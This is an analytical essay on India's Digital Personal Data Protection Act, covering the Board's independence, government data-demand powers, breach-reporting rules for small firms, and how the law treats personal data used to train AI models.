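Under the 2018 draft, the regulator's recovery officers could have arrested and detained people without a court's approval. PRS objected to this power, and dropping it was the right decision.

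Burman also thought little was lost by dropping the regulator's other powers. An inexperienced regulator would have had to learn about privacy in every industry at once, and would probably have regulated some too heavily and others too lightly. Large technology firms could absorb the cost of its mistakes more easily than small ones. A Board that decides individual complaints would instead build up India's first body of decisions on data protection, while businesses tried different ways of complying. He accepted that India might need a full regulator later, when the market was more mature.

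Learning from cases is a sensible way for a new institution to begin. But Burman also hoped to spare businesses a constant stream of new regulations, and the Act doesn't guarantee that, because the power to write them has moved to the ministry. His argument also depends on a steady supply of complaints, and people rarely complain about misuse they can't see. Burman himself wrote that the Board's independence from the executive would be important, and he called the exemptions for government agencies a "major flaw".

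### Who chooses the Board

Chandrasekhar promised in 2022 that the Board would be independent and would only judge cases. Section 28 of the Act says the Board "shall function as an independent body", but the government appoints all its members and approves the hiring of its staff.

Under Rule 17, a committee recommends candidates for chairperson. Storyboard18's *Cabinet Secretary to head Search panel for India’s new data protection board* lists three serving officials and two outside experts as its members. The officials are the Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, and the secretaries of the legal affairs department and the IT ministry. Under the 2018 draft, the Chief Justice of India or another Supreme Court judge would have led the selection committee.

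Members of the Board serve for two years and may be reappointed, whereas the 2018 draft gave the regulator's members a single term of up to five years. The government decides on reappointment, so a member who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy it. She has some protection against dismissal, because the Act limits the grounds to matters such as insolvency, a serious conviction or abuse of office, and the government must hear her first.

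This matters most when the accused is a government department. Chandrasekhar said that even the government was not exempt when a breach occurs, which is true of departments that no exemption covers. But the Board would then have to rule against the government that appoints its members, so "dependent" would have been a better word for it than "toothless". Any fine on a central ministry would also go back to the central government's own account.

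Anyone who loses before the Board can appeal within sixty days to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal, which already hears disputes in the phone industry. The tribunal should try to decide within six months, and its decisions can be appealed to the Supreme Court. The 2022 draft had sent appeals from the Board to the High Courts instead.

The Board still has no chairperson or members, so there is nobody yet whose decisions could be appealed. The IT ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026 and gave candidates thirty days. An official told Hindustan Times that the ministry had not completed the appointments as of 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). In *DPDP Dilemma*, Verma (2026) asks whether the Board is ready for the consent managers that can now apply to it.

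The empty Board also raises a problem for the courts that have been referring people to it. Section 39, which bars civil courts from hearing matters the Board has power to decide, took effect in November 2025, but the Board's power to decide complaints starts only in May 2027. Until then, a claimant can reasonably argue that section 39 does not stop a civil court from hearing her case.

### Government demands for company data

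Section 36, a single sentence, lets the central government, "for the purposes of this Act", require the Board, any data fiduciary or any intermediary to hand over information. An intermediary is a service that carries or hosts other people's material, such as an internet provider or a social network.

In 2024, before the government published draft Rules, Choudhary said the Rules were "crucial for surveillance that the Opposition has complained about". She added that they affected India's reputation as a reliable IT leader and hoped the government would reconsider, according to SFLC.in's *EU’s landmark AI Act has the world watching with a hawk eye*.

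The final Rules did little to reassure her. Rule 23 implements section 36, and the Seventh Schedule lists the purposes for which officials may use it. The IT ministry may ask for information to decide whether a company is large or risky enough to need extra duties, which is harmless enough. But officials can also demand data for the state's own use in the interest of sovereignty or security, or to perform a function under another law. The official can forbid the company to reveal the demand if doing so could harm national security.

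An officer designated for security purposes could ask the company behind the taxi app for a record of every trip to a particular address last month. The company would have to provide it, and the passengers might never know.

In *India Pushes For Digital Privacy With DPDP Rules, 2025* (Bhushan, 2025), Choudhary said that Rule 23 gave the government "broad access to private databases" and created risks for businesses as well as for privacy. "Broad" is fair, because the rule lacks the kind of limits that applied to phone tapping under the old telegraph rules. Those rules required a home secretary to approve each order, and officials normally had to destroy the records within six months. "Access" slightly overstates the power, because officials have to ask the company for the data and cannot log in themselves. Police could also demand records under the law of criminal procedure long before this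 Act.

The words "for the purposes of this Act" should have limited section 36 to enforcing data protection. The Seventh Schedule gives them a much broader meaning, which supports Choudhary's warning about rules that extend the government's powers.

The start date of section 36 is uncertain because the Government of India's official copy of the Act lists two, November 2025 and May 2027. Rule 23 starts on the later date.

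### In the Supreme Court

News publishers have taken the same objection to court. In October 2026 the 21-member Digital News Publishers Association challenged section 36, Rule 23 and the Seventh Schedule. The association argues that these provisions let the government demand any information without a judge's oversight, a test of necessity or proportionality, or notice to the person affected, as Roy and Chatterjee report in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*. The complaint no longer comes only from activists, since the association's members include companies owned by the Ambani and Adani groups, two of India's largest conglomerates.

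The publishers also object that the Act has no exemption for journalism, though the 2018 draft and the 2019 bill both had one. Without it, a reporter investigating a politician's property deals might have to give him notice, ask for his consent and erase his data if he refuses, which the publishers' lawyer called pre-censorship.

On 27 October the court asked the government to respond but declined to suspend the law without first hearing from the government. The court listed the case for 17 November alongside the petitions already pending, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026).

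The judges had already discussed proportionality in August, in the challenge to the Act's amendment of the Right to Information Act. Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether the law could ban the disclosure of personal information outright or had to "adopt a proportionate approach", as Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* That case concerns citizens' access to information about officials, whereas section 17 and Rule 23 deal with the government's access to citizens' data. But if the court insists on proportionality in the Right to Information case, the government will find it harder to defend an exemption whose text no longer mentions proportionality.

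## What the law asks of companies and what it means for AI training data

In 2018 Choudhary's main worry for companies was criminal liability. The 2018 draft made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain, disclose or sell personal data in breach of the law if someone suffered significant harm. All its offences were "cognizable", so the police could arrest without a warrant, and "non-bailable", so the accused had to persuade a court to grant bail.

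Choudhary said in a press comment, reposted as SFLC.in's *Srikrishna Report*, that this "will only make it tougher for businesses" because enforcement came "in fits and bursts". Choudhary, who knew the Information Technology Act well from the Section 66A case, added that India had struggled with its criminal punishments for almost a decade and that people with little understanding of technology were using them against companies and executives.

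Criminal penalties may deter people when fines would not. A clerk who sells a hospital's patient list may have too little money to pay a meaningful fine, and a rich company may treat a fine as a business cost. But innocent managers would also face the threat of arrest without a warrant, and that threat gives a great deal of power to whichever police officer receives the complaint.

The government later adopted a position similar to hers. The 2019 bill kept one main offence, re-identifying people in anonymised data without permission, and the Act has no criminal offences. Instead, the Board can impose fines of up to 200 crore (2 billion) rupees for failing to report a breach or for breaking the rules on children, and up to 50 crore for most other violations. It can also accept a company's promise to fix the problem, which ends the case if the company keeps the promise. Criminal provisions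 in other laws still apply. IAPP notes that the Information Technology Act penalises unauthorised access to computers and can make it a crime.

### Breach deadlines and the cost to small firms

When the government notified the Rules in November 2025, Choudhary was concerned about smaller companies. She told the business site Inc42, in an article reposted as QOSHE's *India's Data Privacy Rules* (2025), that the Rules were "simple in words but will require investment in implementation". Large companies already had security and compliance teams, while smaller ones faced "a lot of restructuring". In her comments to Bhushan, she called the deadlines for reporting a breach "aggressive" and said firms would need outside tools to meet them. She said "forensic disclosures", the findings of an investigation into how a breach happened, "cannot be made within the expected timelines".

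Press accounts disagree about the deadline. The Inc42 article gives 48 hours, but the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), from MeitY, the IT ministry, give 72. The 48 hours is instead the minimum notice that the largest shopping, gaming and social media companies must give users before erasing their data after three years of inactivity.

If a tutoring company with twelve employees discovers at six on a Friday evening that a stranger has copied its pupil records, it must notify the affected families and the Board without delay. It must tell the families what happened, what the consequences may be and how they can protect themselves, and it must give the Board a first description of the breach. By six on Monday evening, it must send the Board a fuller account with the broad facts behind the breach, the steps it has taken and any findings about who was responsible. It can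 ask the Board in writing for more time.

The Rules therefore don't require companies to finish investigating within three days, and Choudhary's objection is too strong if she meant that they do. Amit Das, the founder of Think360.ai, told Bhushan that companies can report what they know so far and add details later. He conceded that finding the scope and cause of a breach at a bank can take far longer than three days, and that short deadlines may encourage scapegoating. But early warnings protect customers from the fraud that often follows a breach. If the tutoring company waited a month for a perfect report, someone could phone parents in the meantime and pretend to collect fees.

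A better objection than Choudhary's is that companies must report every breach, however small. The Act defines a breach to include any accidental disclosure that compromises confidentiality, so an employee who emails one pupil's marks to the wrong parent has caused a breach, and the company must notify both the family and the Board. The GDPR also sets a 72-hour deadline, but it lets a company skip the report to the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

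The Rules also require every company to control access to personal data, keep backups, log who has looked at the data and write security duties into contracts with suppliers. Rule 8(3) makes companies keep personal data and records of its processing for at least a year, even if the customer has deleted her account. The stated reason is that the data may be needed for the purposes for which the government can demand it under Rule 23. A small firm must therefore pay to store and protect information it no longer needs, and a breach will expose more data.

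Other businesspeople thought small firms would cope. Ibrahim Khatri, founder of PrivEzi, told Bhushan that the Rules were "demanding but well within reach". He said firms had 18 months to prepare and could get most of the safeguards from ordinary cloud services and managed security tools. Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs added that encryption, logging and access control are now basic and often automated.

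Khatri and Choudhary both expect small firms to buy tools from outside suppliers, so they disagree less than they seem to. They differ over whether the cost is serious, and neither gives a figure. A firm that already keeps its records with a large cloud provider may only need to switch on features it has paid for, while one that keeps customer details in spreadsheets on several laptops has much more to do.

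Khatri also pointed out that small firms don't have the extra duties of a "significant data fiduciary", a company the government designates because of the amount or sensitivity of its data or the risks it poses. Such a company must appoint a data protection officer in India and arrange an audit and an impact assessment every year. It must also check that its software, including its algorithms, is unlikely to endanger people's rights. In January 2026 the ministry proposed giving these companies 12 months to comply instead of 18, according to S.S. Rana & Co.'s *MeitY Plans To Cut Short DPDP Compliance Timeline* (2026). The law firm thinks companies running AI systems could be designated.

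A junior minister told Parliament in December 2025 that the law already gives start-ups a simplified framework, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). That framework is section 17(3), which lets the government exempt chosen companies, including start-ups, from giving notice, checking accuracy, erasing data and answering requests for access. The exemption does not cover security and breach reporting, the duties behind Choudhary's complaint. So it would take away some of the pupils' rights without giving the tutoring company more time to report a breach.

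### Training an AI model on personal data

To train a language model, a company collects a very large amount of text and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. Much of the text is scraped, meaning copied automatically from web pages, and it inevitably contains names, addresses and opinions. The Act's definition of processing includes collecting, storing and using such data, so training counts as processing.

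For private data, a developer needs either consent or one of the legitimate uses listed in section 7. The list covers things like medical emergencies, employment and public benefits, so it offers little help to a hospital that wants to train a chatbot on its patients' messages. A patient who writes to book an appointment has volunteered her data for that purpose only. The GDPR also allows a company to process data without consent if its "legitimate interests" outweigh the person's interests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* points out that the Act has no equivalent.

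A patient may also withdraw her consent. The hospital can then erase her messages, but the trained model may still reflect them, and removing one person's influence from it is very difficult. Her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, but the Act doesn't say whether the hospital may keep using the model.

Section 3(c)(ii), the public data exclusion, exempts personal data from the Act if the data principal, or someone legally required to publish it, made it public. The Act's example is a woman who reveals personal data while blogging her views. Under the Act, a developer who scrapes her blog doesn't need her consent and has no duty to notify her or keep the copy secure.

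Few other countries exclude public data this broadly. The GDPR has no such exclusion, and Singapore waives consent for such data but keeps its other data protection duties. Darugar and Rajkotwala observe in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act* that the Indian exclusion has no limit on scale or purpose. It also does not specify whether a person has "made" a post public if an app's default settings did so, or what happens if she deletes the post after a developer has copied it.

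The third possibility is the research exemption. Under Section 17(2)(b), the Act does not apply to processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision specific to a data principal. The Rules require researchers to use only the data they need, keep it only as long as they need it, make reasonable efforts to ensure its accuracy and protect it from breaches. Researchers do not have to ask permission or notify anyone.

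Companies as well as universities can use the exemption, but Darugar and Rajkotwala doubt that it covers much commercial training. They argue that research usually has a defined dataset and a clear end, while a commercial model is a lasting product that may later be used to rank, score or profile people. They would treat such uses as decisions even when a human makes the final choice.

This seems right for a model that screens job applicants and less obvious for one that translates recipes, since translating a recipe involves no decision about anyone. Cases between these two are harder. A bank might train a model on old borrowers' records and use it only to judge new applicants. The bank makes no decision about the old borrowers, but it uses their data to decide about other people, and "a Data Principal" could mean either group. The Board or a court will have to choose. Even the recipe translator's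 developer must show that the work is "research" and not just product development, and the Act doesn't define "research".

The Act covers processing in India, and processing abroad only if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. A developer in Tokyo that sells only to Japanese customers can scrape Indian websites without following the Act, whoever posted the data. If the developer launches its chatbot in India, the Act probably applies, though the developer might argue that it finished training before offering anything to Indians. The 2019 bill would also have covered foreign companies that profile people in India.

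### One phone number in three places

Take Kavita, who gives piano lessons in Pune. Her mobile number appears on three web pages, and a developer in Bengaluru scrapes all of them to train a chatbot.

| Where the number appears | Who made it public | Does the Act cover the developer's copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Kavita's own public page, advertising lessons | Kavita | No |
| A friend's public post recommending her | The friend, who had no legal duty to publish it | Yes |
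| A company filing that an official must publish by law | The official | No |

The filing falls outside the Act because the law requires its publication. If the law only required Kavita to send the number to an official, and the official leaked it, the Act would apply.

The table treats each copy separately, but the Act may not. It excludes "personal data" that the data principal has made public, and the number is the same on all three pages. The developer could argue that once Kavita had published it herself, the friend's copy lost its protection too. On this reading, the friend's copy would be protected only if Kavita had never advertised her number and no official had been required to publish it. That helps developers but is hard on Kavita, who may have taken down her advertisement years ago.

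Either way, the developer will struggle to sort the copies. It sees only ten digits on a page and usually can't tell whether Kavita runs the account that posted them. Other websites may have copied the official filing. Developers also routinely remove duplicate text before training, and may keep the friend's post and delete Kavita's. They may have bought or downloaded the data from someone else, with no record of where each line came from. Storyboard18's *India’s DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias in a legal gray zone as 2025 ends* (2025) reports that policy experts see the same difficulty with mixed datasets in general.

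A simple program can find and delete most ten-digit phone numbers. It is much harder to delete a friend's remark that Kavita has stopped teaching because of her back operation. That remark is also Kavita's personal data, and it is more private than her number.

### The request to free public data

In August 2025 the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, asked the ministry to amend the Act so that developers could train models on publicly available personal data. IAMAI said it was "practically unfeasible" to check whether people had published all of this data themselves, according to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*. Data that someone published under a legal duty might resurface elsewhere long afterwards. IAMAI thought the restrictions would hurt start-ups and smaller developers most. Two of its members, the telecoms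 company Reliance Jio and the broadcaster Culver Max Entertainment, disagreed with the submission.

Kavita's case supports the practical complaint, but the proposed remedy is broader than the problem. Until the law was amended, IAMAI wanted the government to use its power under section 17(5) to exempt companies that were "processing personal data solely for training or fine-tuning of AI models". That wording isn't limited to public data, so, read literally, it would let the hospital train its chatbot on patients' private messages without asking them.

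Darugar and Rajkotwala reject any blanket permission. They accept that the Act doesn't apply to a dataset made up entirely of excluded data, and that only Parliament could change this. But if the dataset also contains data that isn't excluded, the developer must follow the Act for that part. They want the Board to define "made publicly available" by whether the person made a meaningful choice, so that default settings and brief accidental exposure would not count.

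Ayush Sahay, a lawyer writing for IAPP, takes a position between theirs and IAMAI's. He describes a civic technology group that wanted to build a multilingual model from parliamentary debates but was unsure whether it could lawfully use them. He argues that requiring consent for every piece of public data is unworkable, but that unrestricted use would undermine privacy. He would give start-ups and researchers temporary relief under section 17(5) if they kept the data secure, limited its use and disclosed the kinds of data they trained on. His proposal is a better use of section 17(5) than IAMAI's, because Kavita would keep some protection and the developer would not have to trace every phone number to its source.

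The government has not made its position clear. In August 2024 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the upper house of Parliament that the Act, including its consent requirements, applied to the scraping of public user data. His statement is true of the friend's post but not of Kavita's own page. A minister's answer cannot override the text of the Act.

The government does not appear to have replied publicly to IAMAI. On 31 October 2026 the ministry launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) reports that the framework is meant to give developers wider access to good datasets while protecting privacy, intellectual property and institutions' control of their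 data. The framework could help the hospital share records safely, but a handbook cannot settle what section 3(c)(ii) means.

Ministers have said they are willing to amend the Act for the sake of journalism. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said so the day after the news publishers went to the Supreme Court (Kumar, *DPDP Act does not curtail freedom of press*, 2026). Unnamed government sources later said that newsrooms were not data fiduciaries because the term covers businesses such as banks and telecom operators (The Hitavada, *Newsrooms, journalists not covered under DPDP Act, say Govt sources*, 2026). The Act's definition has no such limit, so it includes both newspapers and AI developers.

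### What Choudhary's argument implies for AI

Choudhary does not appear to have commented publicly on how the Act treats AI training data. The following account of what she might say is an inference from her 2018 essay with Moglen.

The essay's central point was that one person's choices about data expose other people. Kavita's friend exposed her by posting her number, so Choudhary would probably want to keep the Act's protection for data posted by others and oppose IAMAI's exemption. She would probably also find the public data exclusion too broad. Kavita published her number to attract pupils, and a law based on people's control over their data would not treat that as permission for every later use.

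A general standard of care, which the essay preferred to consent, would also suit AI training better than the Act's test. The law could require every developer to remove phone numbers and medical details from training data, and to stop its model from revealing any that remain. The developer would then treat all three copies of Kavita's number the same way, without needing to know who had posted them. This would address IAMAI's practical complaint and still protect Kavita's privacy.

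Filtering would cost money, though, and Choudhary has complained about what the Rules cost small companies. A start-up with five engineers would find it harder to afford than Google. IAMAI uses the same concern for small firms to argue for an exemption, so Choudhary would have to explain why that concern justifies lighter duties after a breach but not in training a model.
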